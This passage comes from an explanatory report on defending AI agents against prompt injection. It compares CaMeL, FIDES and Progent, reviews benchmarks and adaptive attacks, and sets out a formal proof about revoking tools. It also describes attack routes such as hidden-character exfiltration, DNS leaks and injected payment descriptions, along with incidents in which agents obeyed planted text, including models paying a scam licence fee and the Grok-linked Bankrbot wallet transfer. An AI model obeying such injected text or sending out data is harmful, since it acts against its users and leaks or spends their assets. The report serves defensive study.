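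Suppose the message also contains a stranger's order to forward the latest sales figures. Only the quarantined model reads the order, and it can't search the mailbox or send anything. The planner has already written its program, which has no step for fetching sales figures. The attacker can change only the value of `flight`. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe the same limit for an assistant that sends the day's schedule to the user's boss. An injection in the calendar can alter the message's text, but it can't add a step or change the recipient.

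A developer can narrow this gap by accepting only text in the format of a flight number. The forged airline email would still work, because its false number has the right format.

### Six ways to restrict an agent

CaMeL is an example of one of the six design patterns that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe. Each pattern makes the agent less flexible so that an attacker's text can't trigger a harmful action.

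| Pattern | How it restricts the agent | What an injection can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never reads their results | Pick a listed action, if the injection is in the user's own request |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads any data | Change the content of those calls |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Get its own document misclassified |
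| Dual LLM | The planner refers to untrusted text by name and never reads it | Corrupt the quarantined model's answer |
| Code, then execute | The planner writes a program for software to run | Corrupt values that the program uses |
| Context minimisation | Software removes the user's request before the model writes its reply | Influence the search that the request started |

These limits reduce an agent's usefulness more for some tasks than for others. A database agent that can't read the results of its queries can't tell whether they answer the question. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect an email assistant to lose less, because untrusted messages rarely need to determine which actions it takes and in what order. They doubt that a general-purpose agent built on current models can offer reliable guarantees.

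### How FIDES and Progent differ from CaMeL

FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, keeps the usual loop in which a planner model chooses one action at a time. When a tool returns a result, software compares the result's label with the context's label. If adding the result would make the context untrusted, the software stores it in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. In the itinerary task, the planner would pass that name to a quarantined model, then pass the name of the variable holding the answer to the sending tool.

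FIDES checks two policies. An action with real consequences may go ahead only if the decision to take it is based on trusted data, and information may go only to people its label allows to read it. The policies can treat a decision differently from an argument, so they can require the recipient of a message to be trusted without requiring the same of its text.

Because FIDES plans as it goes, it can handle some tasks that depend on what an email contains. In an example from Costa and colleagues, a user asks the agent to check three emails for a meeting request and create a calendar event if it finds one. The quarantined model may answer only yes or no, and the planner sees that answer. An attacker can turn a no into a yes, but can't fit a command into one bit. FIDES therefore records the type of each answer in its label, so that a policy can accept a yes or no from an untrusted source while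 rejecting free text.

Progent has no data labels. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, use rules about tool names and arguments, and the monitor blocks any call that no rule allows. A language model writes the rules for each task and proposes changes as the agent learns more. If $A(P)$ is the set of calls that policy $P$ allows, the new policy $P'$ takes effect automatically only when

$$A(P') \subseteq A(P)$$

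A solver, which is ordinary mathematical software, checks this condition. Any change that would allow a new call needs approval.

In their example, the user asks an agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice. At first the policy allows only a search for that email. In it, Alice asks for a summary of recent emails to be sent on Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent therefore needs permission to read mail and post to Slack, and somebody has to approve the expansion. Once the agent looks up the right Slack name, the policy automatically narrows to that recipient. The agent later reads an email containing an instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. Even if this leads the model that writes the policy to propose a rule allowing it, the solver detects that the rule would allow a new call, and the approver can refuse it.

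Developers can put Progent between an existing agent and its tools without changing the agent, whereas CaMeL and FIDES require them to rebuild the agent's planning. But Progent can't determine whether an allowed argument came from the user or from an attacker's email. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) adds that Progent's guarantee depends on the rules being right, and that people easily make mistakes when writing them by hand.

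### Results on fixed attacks

All three systems' developers tested them on AgentDojo. Narisetty and colleagues summarise CaMeL's results, and they repeated the Progent test in June 2026. In the table, the first figure in each pair is for the undefended agent.

| System | Agent's model | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | o3 | None with CaMeL, within its threat model | 84% → 77% |
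| FIDES | GPT-4o | 152 → 0 | 84% → 50% |
| Progent | GPT-4o | 39.9% → 1.0% | Little change |
| Progent, repeated by Narisetty and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 25.8% → 4.2% | 45.2% → 27.1% |

The rows come from different models and conditions, so they can't be used to rank the systems. CaMeL lost only seven percentage points, but it used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens.

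FIDES reduced task completion far more than its paper's summary suggests. Costa and colleagues report that it completed 8% more tasks than a basic planner, but the same policies applied to that planner and blocked it whenever it read anything untrusted. The table compares FIDES with an unrestricted agent, averaged over AgentDojo's four settings without attacks. Some of the reduction came from GPT-4o's mistakes with variables. With o1, an OpenAI model that reasons before it answers, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks, up from 41% with GPT-4o.

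Progent's headline attack success rate of 1.0% comes from a test in which software approved every policy expansion the language model proposed, to simulate a careless user. This made the guarantee irrelevant, so the result depends on how rarely the model proposed a harmful permission. When Shi and colleagues froze the first policy, which the model had written before reading anything untrusted, attacks succeeded 2.5% of the time. With a careful human reviewer, none succeeded. The researchers also left out two attacks that steer the agent towards a different legitimate hotel, because Progent doesn't try to prevent an agent from misusing actions its task allows.

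### Adaptive attacks on external enforcement

Tests with fixed attacks had made in-model defences look much stronger than they were, and could do the same for limits enforced outside the model. Shi and colleagues tried three adaptive attacks on Progent, including an automated search, and found that attack success rose only marginally.

Narisetty and colleagues then tested Progent with an adaptive attack of their own. The attack presented the harmful action as a necessary step the user had already authorised, in the hope that the policy-writing model would permit it. It succeeded 2.6% of the time, compared with 4.2% for the standard attack. The researchers suspect that the softer wording also made the agent less likely to obey, so the weakness of the attack may explain the low rate as much as Progent does.

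The study was small. It used a model with 7 billion parameters both as the agent and to write the policies, and covered eight user tasks in each of three settings. In the office setting, no attack worked even on the undefended agent, which ignored the injection and answered the user's question. Adding Progent still reduced the share of tasks completed there from 56.3% to 28.5%. Across all three settings, Progent required about 15 times as many model calls per task. Better policy-writing might reduce the drop in completed tasks, since Shi and colleagues found little or none with GPT-4o. Narisetty and colleagues work for LaunchSafe, a company that is building security tools on this approach, so they have a commercial interest in its success, but they acknowledge that one weak attack can't establish that Progent is robust.

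In the same month, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) tested ten defences in *AutoDojo* by having a language model repeatedly rewrite injections, given only the number of user tasks each one had hijacked. On GPT-4o-mini, five of the defences had kept the success rate of fixed attacks close to zero. The rewritten attacks had some success against four of those five, but not against Progent. PIGuard, which had blocked every fixed attack, let 28.0% through. This is better evidence for Progent than the test by Narisetty and colleagues, although the attacking model wasn't given any information about which defence it faced and couldn't design attacks around Progent's rules.

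AgentDojo gives agents separate tools for jobs such as email and banking, so rules can restrict them by tool name. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that do everything by running commands on a computer, and measured an average attack success rate of 19.6% across 19 models. A rule about which tools such agents may use would restrict them very little, and a rule about arguments would have to interpret whole commands.

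CaMeL has done worse on newly written cases than on AgentDojo's original ones. In *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), attacks succeeded 17.5% of the time with no defence and 2.5% with CaMeL, but the agent with CaMeL completed only 27.5% of its tasks. With PromptArmor, which uses a language model to filter injections, attacks succeeded 7.5% of the time and the agent completed 90% of its tasks. All these percentages are multiples of 2.5, which suggests about 40 cases, so the two defences may differ by only two successful attacks but about 25 completed tasks.

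### A proof about when to take tools away

No benchmark can guarantee that every attack will fail. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, November 2026) presents PlanTERS, a framework that proves such guarantees for some agents. It starts from the problem that useful agents disclose private data on purpose. For example, if a user wants the assistant to send their calendar to anyone who requests a meeting, a rule against any disclosure would forbid the task.

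PlanTERS therefore compares the real agent with an imaginary reference agent. Both follow the same plan under the same monitor, but the reference agent's model never obeys untrusted text. Take two runs, $r_1$ and $r_2$, in which the user's secrets differ. They form a leak if the attacker does the same thing in both and sees different results:

$$\text{Act}(r_1) = \text{Act}(r_2), \qquad \text{Obs}(r_1) \neq \text{Obs}(r_2)$$

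The real agent is relatively secure if an attacker who can tell two secrets apart through an injection could also do so by sending some message to the reference agent. An injected order to send the calendar is acceptable by this standard because an ordinary meeting request would have revealed the same calendar. An injected order to send a password reset code violates the standard because the reference agent never sends one.

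The central result concerns a "fence", a rule that takes tools away from the agent partway through its task. Dongol proves that an agent is relatively secure if the monitor revokes every tool an injection could call no later than the first untrusted read, and never gives those tools back. The timing is important because a model may obey an instruction at any point after reading it. Dongol shows this with a plan that reads both an untrusted email and a secret:

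| When the monitor revokes the sending tool | What an injection can send |
|---|---|
| After the agent reads the email and then the secret | The secret |
| After the email but before the secret | Private data already in the agent's memory |
| Before the email | Nothing |

A fence would prevent the assistant from completing the itinerary task, which requires sending a message after reading the airline's email. Relative security doesn't measure this loss, because the reference agent works under the same fence. A monitor that blocked every action would also pass a test of relative security, so a developer has to test usefulness separately.

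The proof assumes that the agent fixes its plan before it reads anything untrusted, so it doesn't cover ordinary agents, in which the model chooses each tool call as it goes. It also assumes that each injection causes a single tool call, and that when the model obeys an injection doesn't depend on the user's secrets or the monitor's responses. Dongol also leaves out multi-agent systems, malicious tools, mistakes in the plan, and tools such as search engines whose replies depend on the query. The framework covers only leaks, so it doesn't address an injection that deletes files without revealing anything.

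Even within that scope, relative security can permit a serious loss. Suppose the reference agent tells anyone who guesses a secret number whether the guess is right. An injection that reveals the whole number still meets the definition, because an attacker could have told any two numbers apart by making the right guess to the reference agent. But the attacker learns in one message what might have taken thousands of guesses. The proof assistant Isabelle checked the theorems, so any doubt about the result concerns these definitions and assumptions.

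### Actions that untrusted text has to trigger

Separating plans from data works best when the user specifies the whole task in advance. Costa and colleagues sorted AgentDojo's tasks by whether the right actions depend on what the agent reads. The actions depend on it in 5% of office tasks and 10% of travel tasks, but in 44% of banking tasks and 43% of Slack tasks. Many of the banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. FIDES blocked most of these tasks, as its policies require.

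Ma and colleagues found that attacks succeed far more often when the user doesn't specify an action and instead lets the content determine what the agent does. Agents are most useful when people can delegate like this, so developers can't treat such tasks as rare exceptions.

Restricting an answer to yes or no helps only when a wrong answer would do no harm. For the travel refund, an invented approval would produce the same yes as a real one, and the indistinguishability proof applies to monitors as well as models. CaMeL asks the user to endorse the action, which leaves the decision to a person who may know no more than the agent.

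### Misleading text and side channels

A monitor that checks tool calls doesn't prevent misleading summaries. Costa and colleagues note that an email could instruct the quarantined model to return an empty summary, and that their usual policy would allow the agent to send it. A stricter policy could require trusted text as well as a trusted recipient, but then the agent couldn't send summaries of ordinary mail. CaMeL's developers explicitly don't aim to prevent this kind of harm.

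Altered text can also carry private data. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a quarantined model that hides sensitive information in invisible characters when it drafts a reply to an attacker's email. Confidentiality labels can help, because the draft inherits the labels of everything the model read while writing it. The interpreter can then block the draft from being sent outside the company, but it will also block a harmless draft that drew on the same data.

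Side channels are harder to close, because they reveal information through what an agent does as well as what it sends. Suppose the agent sends one of two fixed replies, depending on a private fact. Neither reply contains private data, so both pass a check of their contents, but the recipient can infer the fact from which one arrives. Dongol proves that this kind of leak gets past labels like those in CaMeL's normal mode. Dongol has not analysed CaMeL's strict mode, which labels values according to the conditions that determined them. FIDES guarantees only that data doesn't flow directly to the wrong person. Costa and colleagues write that to prevent indirect leaks as well, a system would essentially have to forbid publicly visible actions once the agent had read anything private.

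### Wrong labels and tired approvers

Labels protect an agent only if somebody assigns them correctly. In the FIDES tests, Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any AgentDojo attack used it. No attack succeeded, which shows that enforcement works when the labels match the attacks. The tests don't show that developers would choose the right labels without knowing the attacks in advance. Narisetty and colleagues point out that the deployed form of FIDES treats data without a label as trusted. Labels can also be wrong from the start, for example when a user pastes a stranger's text into a request.

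When the policy doesn't clearly allow or forbid an action, many systems ask the user. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people may approve unsafe actions. Checking a draft is fairly easy on a desktop screen but much harder through a voice assistant, and even an attentive reader will miss hidden characters. People who aren't computer experts can't judge many of the commands a file assistant proposes.

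Asking users for approval less often should help. Only 6% of Progent's policy updates in the AgentDojo tests needed approval. But the reviewer in those tests was assumed to know a good deal about security and to reject malicious addresses, so the attack success rate of zero doesn't show how well ordinary users would review requests over months.

The protection an approval gives also depends on how specific it is. Dongol analyses an agent that needs permission for each message it sends. If the user approves the next message without specifying its text or recipient, an injected call can use up the permission first, and the monitor then blocks the user's own reply. If the user approves the exact text and recipient, an injected call can send only what the user has already approved.

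### Coverage by attack route

No study has tested external enforcement against every kind of attack on agents, so the ratings below are inferences from how the three systems work. A rating of "Stops" depends on the monitor checking every call and the policy being correct.

| Attack route | Effect of enforcement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Injected command to use a tool or recipient the task doesn't need | Stops | The monitor refuses the call, even if the model obeys the command |
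| Injected command that needs only permitted actions | Limits | The call passes, but caps and fixed recipients reduce the damage |
| Injected command that alters a summary or reply | Mostly misses | Monitors check actions; labels can still keep private data from outsiders |
| False claim of permission | Limits | The monitor can demand proof from a protected record, if one exists |
| False data in an email, document or tool result | Mostly misses | The action is legitimate and only the value is wrong; a spending cap limits the loss |
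| False record in the agent's memory | Limits | A label helps if it stays attached when the agent saves and retrieves the record |
| Command in a tool's description | Limits | Rules about calls still apply, but FIDES treats descriptions as trusted |
| Harmful code inside a tool | Misses | The code runs after the monitor has approved the call; it needs separate isolation |
| Backdoor that makes the agent take a forbidden action | Limits | Fixed rules still apply, but a compromised model may write the plan or the policy |
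| Trained bias towards a product or opinion | Misses | Every choice the agent makes is one the policy allows |

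## What agent deployers can do

Limits outside the model make an agent less useful, use computing power or take up staff time. How much of this is worth accepting depends partly on whether anyone attacks agents outside laboratories, and on what those attackers want.

### Attacks seen in use

In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues (2026) checked 1.2 billion web addresses and confirmed about 15,300 injected instructions on 11,700 pages, or roughly one page in 100,000. Most would do little harm to an agent's user. More than half were meant to make AI systems produce garbage, and thousands came from site owners who wanted to catch bots or stop AI companies from reusing their text. Only 13 were meant to extract secrets or a system prompt. These mainly targeted customer-support agents, which may have access to user data and payment systems. In 5,200 trials with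 13 models, smaller models followed the injected instructions up to 8% of the time when given a page as plain text, and less often when also given its structure.

In April 2026 Google published a similar search of Common Crawl. Its researchers mostly found pranks, self-promotion and requests to leave a site alone, and the few attempts at theft were crude. Malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google didn't give the counts, so the rise could be a few dozen pages or thousands. The researchers looked for well-known phrases, so they would have missed attacks in new wording, and neither search covered email.

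Criminals are starting to sell tools for attacks by email. Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground*, published in July 2026, describes tools that generate emails, PDFs, calendar invitations and web pages with hidden instructions, sold by subscription from about $150 a month. Proofpoint's researchers saw the advertisements and samples of the output, but hadn't seen criminals use the technique regularly or on a large scale. They suspect criminals have little reason to change their methods while deceiving people still works.

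A few live attacks have had a clear purpose. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found two campaigns on real websites. One site posed as documentation for a programming library and told coding agents to buy a $3 licence key with cryptocurrency. Zscaler tested its own agent on the sites with 26 different models, and four of the models paid. Mascellino mentions no victims. In March 2026 Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported a scam page with hidden text meant to get it past an AI that checks advertisements. A Russia-aligned group put an injection in malware to disrupt AI analysis of the code, according to The Hacker News' *Russia-Aligned UAC-0099 Plants Nuclear Weapon Prompt in Malware to Disrupt AI Analysis* (2026).

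The clearest financial loss came in May 2026. Bankrbot, an agent that carries out cryptocurrency transactions, could spend from a wallet linked to Grok, xAI's chatbot. An attacker posted an encoded message on X, Grok decoded it, and Bankrbot treated Grok's output as an order to transfer 3 billion tokens. OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) values them at $150,000 to $200,000. The transfer is recorded on a public blockchain, but the explanation of its cause comes from later investigators. One of them, the security firm Zealynx, says Bankrbot's founder confirmed that an earlier version had blocked transfers triggered by Grok's replies, and that this safeguard was gone by launch. Giskard (2026) reports that about 80% of the money was recovered, but only after token holders tracked down the attacker.

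In December 2026 the instructions came from a legitimate supplier, Alibaba Cloud. Its official command-line tool, which developers use to manage their cloud accounts, answered some queries by instructing the AI agent running them to send back the computer's login name, the address of the project's code and the agent's own operating instructions, among other things. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) traces the case to a developer's forum post and a statement by the company. Alibaba Cloud called the instructions a measure against suspected automated abuse and said it would stop sending them. The developer sent nothing, and there is no evidence that any agent did. The connection had a valid certificate, which identified the sender but was not a reason for the agent to obey.

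Vendors often count demonstrations as incidents, though a demonstration shows only that a product was open to attack, not that anyone lost anything. Cycode's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* lists EchoLeak, a flaw that researchers found in Microsoft 365 Copilot, among the "real 2025 incidents" behind an industry list of risks. It also mentions that a compromised coding assistant, Amazon Q, had more than 950,000 installs, but that figure counts copies in use, not people harmed. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, names more than a dozen products in which people have shown that an injection could steal data, and says the vendors promptly fixed almost all of them.

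The published record contains few confirmed losses, but this may not last. David C points out that SQL injection was first described in the 1990s, but attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites relied on databases and few had protected themselves. Average rates on the web are also a poor guide to the risk for an agent that pays out money, since attackers have more reason to write to it.

### Three design rules

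Willison warns that an agent is vulnerable to data theft if it combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. He calls this combination the "lethal trifecta" and advises people who assemble their own tools to avoid it entirely. An agent can leak data in ways that are easy to overlook, such as loading an image or offering the user a link. *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* (Poireault, 2026) describes a demonstration in which customer records were leaked through DNS, the system computers use to look up internet addresses.

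The rule would exclude many agents that companies already run if it were applied as a flat ban. McKerchar, of the security company Sophos, writes that such agents often have all three properties. Some of these agents are fairly safe. For example, a shop's agent might read a customer's email, look up the order and reply. If software shows it only the logged-in customer's orders and lets it reply only to that customer, an attacker can get only their own order history. By contrast, an agent that has no private data and can't send messages, but can issue refunds, passes Willison's test even though an injection could cost the shop a lot of money.

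Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) closes that gap by treating any change the agent can make in the same way as sending data out. Within one session, an agent may have no more than two of the following:

- untrusted input
- access to sensitive systems or private data
- the ability to change something or communicate externally

An agent that needs all three must be supervised, for example by a person who approves its actions. Meta applies this to an email assistant, which could read mail only from trusted senders, have no access to private data, or send messages only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft. An agent may also change its permissions partway through a session. It could browse the web first, then permanently lose the ability to communicate externally before it opens internal systems. This is much like the fence in Dongol's proof.

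The Rule of Two is too strict for small refunds. A refund agent has all three properties, so somebody would have to approve every $10 payment, even if a cap on refunds made an occasional wrong one cheaper than the approver's time. The rule is too weak when the agent's answer can itself cause harm. *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant* (Vissers and Van hamme, 2026) describes a test on a digital bank in which the researchers sent a customer account €0.02 with an injection in the payment's description field. When the account holder asked about recent transactions, the bank's assistant could deliver a personalised phishing message. An assistant that only reads transactions and answers its user satisfies the rule, yet people have good reason to trust what they read inside their bank's app. Meta acknowledges that the rule doesn't cover false information in an agent's answer,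 but classes this as a lower-consequence outcome, which seems wrong for a bank.

David C relays a rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. This would have worked well against Alibaba Cloud's instructions, because a cloud provider has no right to read the files on a customer's laptop. The agent would have lost access to those files when it read the provider's response.

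Taken literally, however, David C's rule would stop the email assistant from forwarding a flight number. The airline can't send mail from the user's account, so after reading the airline's email the assistant couldn't either. Systems such as CaMeL avoid this problem by letting the agent use a value from an email without letting the email determine which action the agent takes. The rule also doesn't protect against people who lie to get something they're allowed to request, such as a customer who asks for a refund by falsely claiming that a parcel never arrived. And it leaves unclear which privileges the agent should have after reading text from several people. Keeping only the privileges they all share would be safe, but after a few emails from strangers the agent would have almost none.

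### A refund agent, worked through

All three rules deal with kinds of access, but a deployer also has to decide how much of each kind to allow. A shop might want an agent to read customers' emails, look up their orders and issue refunds. It can start by listing who can write to each source the agent reads.

| Input | Who can write to it | What the shop can do |
|---|---|---|
| Emails and attachments | Anyone who knows the address | Treat them as requests, never as proof of identity or approval |
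| Sender's address | Anyone who forges one or takes over an account | Make the customer log in before the agent opens an order |
| Order record | The shop's software, but customers fill in names and gift notes | Give the agent only the fields it needs |
| Delivery status | The carrier | Fetch it from the carrier, not from the email |
| Refund rules | Staff | Restrict and record changes |
| Notes on earlier cases | The agent, and so indirectly anyone whose email it has read | Keep each customer's notes separate |
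| Model and tool descriptions | Suppliers | Fix the versions and repeat tests after updates |

Free-text fields inside trusted records are the easiest inputs to overlook. A stranger can put text in front of an agent through a gift note, just as through the description field in the Bunq test.

The agent's own login to the order system may give it access to every customer's orders. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid credential can let an agent into a system without establishing which actions anyone has authorised. The lookup tool should therefore take the customer's identity from the customer's login session and give the model no way to change it.

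The refund tool can be equally narrow. It accepts only an order number. Ordinary software then checks that the order belongs to the customer, calculates the most the shop could owe, subtracts earlier refunds and pays the original card. The model can't name another account, so an instruction to pay a stranger fails even if the model obeys it. At worst, the tool refunds a customer who doesn't deserve it.

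Caps limit how much money an attacker can take. Suppose a shop lets its agent approve refunds of up to $50 automatically, one per customer every 90 days, with a total of $2,000 a day. An attacker with one account and a real order can take $50. With 120 such accounts, the attacker could take $6,000 over a three-day weekend when nobody looks at the log. The shop should compare that $6,000 with the cost of checking the log more often. Once the daily total is reached, the agent should pass further requests to staff. If it refused them, an attacker could use up the allowance to block genuine refunds.

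Staff also decide on any refund above $50, any second refund within 90 days and any request to pay a different account. They should see the order and delivery records as well as the agent's summary, which an injection may have influenced. The software must verify that a person gave each approval. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes research on Anthropic's browser assistant, Claude for Chrome, which started some built-in tasks after a user's click without checking that the click was real, so another browser extension could forge it.

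David C recommends logging enough to identify suspicious activity, potentially including the model's full input and output and every tool call. Failed calls are especially useful for spotting attacks, because attackers usually have to refine an attack before it works. If the payment software rejects five refund calls after emails from one customer, somebody should read those emails even though no money moved. The agent must not be able to edit the log, and the shop has to restrict who can read it because it contains customers' messages.

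A shop can't easily recover a refund once it has reached the customer's bank. Software can hold each refund for 24 hours so that staff can cancel it, though this makes honest customers wait another day. In the Bankrbot case, the attacker sold the tokens immediately, and recovering the money depended on identifying a person. Nobody can take back a reply the agent has sent, so the shop might restrict replies about refunds to a few fixed texts. After an attack, staff should delete the notes the agent wrote about the affected cases, along with any later notes based on them.

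### Models, tools and memory

Checks on incoming email don't help if the model, a tool or a stored note is already compromised. A shop that runs a downloaded model can compare the file and its chat template with the maker's originals, and ask who trained any adapter. A shop that uses a model on a provider's servers can't inspect it, so it needs advance notice of changes and its own test cases to rerun after each one. If a backdoor gets past those tests, the refund caps still hold, because the payment software enforces them independently of the model.

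Keeping each tool at a fixed version protects the shop from a bad update, such as the one that made an email package copy every message to the package's maker. It wouldn't have helped with Alibaba Cloud's tool, because the instructions seem to have come from the company's servers. The developer received the same instructions through a different program that identified itself as the official tool. The shop should also block each tool from contacting any address it doesn't need, and apply this limit to DNS lookups as well as web traffic.

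The simplest way to protect an agent's memory is to store less free text in it. The refund agent's notes could have fixed fields for the order number, the amount and the decision, which software fills from the shop's own records, so that a stranger's wording never enters them. This would also leave out useful details, such as a customer's explanation of a recurring fault, so staff might add those by hand.

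### Suppliers, standards and the remaining risk

A supplier's success rate means little until the buyer knows how the supplier obtained it. These questions cover the main differences between published tests:

- Did the attackers know about the defence and revise their attacks, and how many attempts did they get?
- Does the percentage count attempts, or test cases in which at least one attempt worked?
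- How many ordinary tasks did the agent complete with the defence switched on?
- Which model version and safeguards did the test use, and did the agent have similar tools and inputs to the buyer's?
- Did the test include false data, planted memory records and altered tools, or only injected instructions?
- Where did the training data and feedback come from, and who could have changed them?
- How much notice will the supplier give before changing the model or a tool?

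An agent's inputs matter because the same model can do well or badly depending on what else it can read. In Zscaler's second test, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged a fake cryptocurrency site genuine when they had no trusted reference for the real one. When Zscaler supplied the genuine site for comparison, no model was fooled.

Buyers should also distrust claims of complete protection. David C advises them to beware of any product said to "stop" prompt injection and to prefer suppliers who can explain how their product reduces the risk. Willison considers a 95% detection rate, which lets through 50 of every 1,000 injections, a failing grade in web security.

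Suppliers may refer to official guidance or industry lists. OWASP, a non-profit organisation known for its lists of software risks, published the *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* in December 2025. The version on FINOS's website begins with the hijacking of an agent's goals and has separate entries for supply chains, memory and context poisoning, and the exploitation of people's trust in agents. It therefore covers several attacks that need no injected instruction. But the list sets no pass mark, so a buyer who hears that a supplier addresses all ten risks learns which problems the supplier considered, but not how often attacks succeed.

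David C's recommendations follow TS 104 223, a standard from the European body ETSI that sets baseline security requirements for AI models and systems. On 1 May 2026, the American agency CISA, the US National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK published joint guidance on adopting AI agents (CISA, 2026). TechInformed reports that the guidance groups the risks into five categories: privileges, design and configuration, behaviour, structure, and accountability.

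Responsibility for an agent is hard to assign because its parts usually come from several companies. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, divides security practices among the model, the guardrails and architecture around it, the software that runs the agent, and the tools. The maker of one part may know nothing about the others. Willison notes that vendors can fix flaws in their own products but can't protect people who combine tools from different sources. Only the company that puts the parts together can see the whole risk, so it should name someone who accepts that risk and can switch the agent off.

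But that company doesn't bear all the harm. The shop pays for wrong refunds, while its customers suffer if the agent leaks their addresses or sends them a phishing message. A cap chosen only to limit the shop's losses doesn't protect customers, so the limits on what the agent can read and send need a separate justification.

David C advises giving up on systems that can't tolerate the remaining risk. That would rule out, for example, an agent that reads suppliers' emails and can change the account details the company uses to pay them. A forged request may look exactly like a genuine one, and a single change could redirect every later payment to that supplier. A spending cap would help little because the payments themselves are legitimate and may be large. The agent could still prepare the change for an employee, who would confirm it by calling a number already on file. If there are too many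 requests to check by phone, the company shouldn't give the agent this job.
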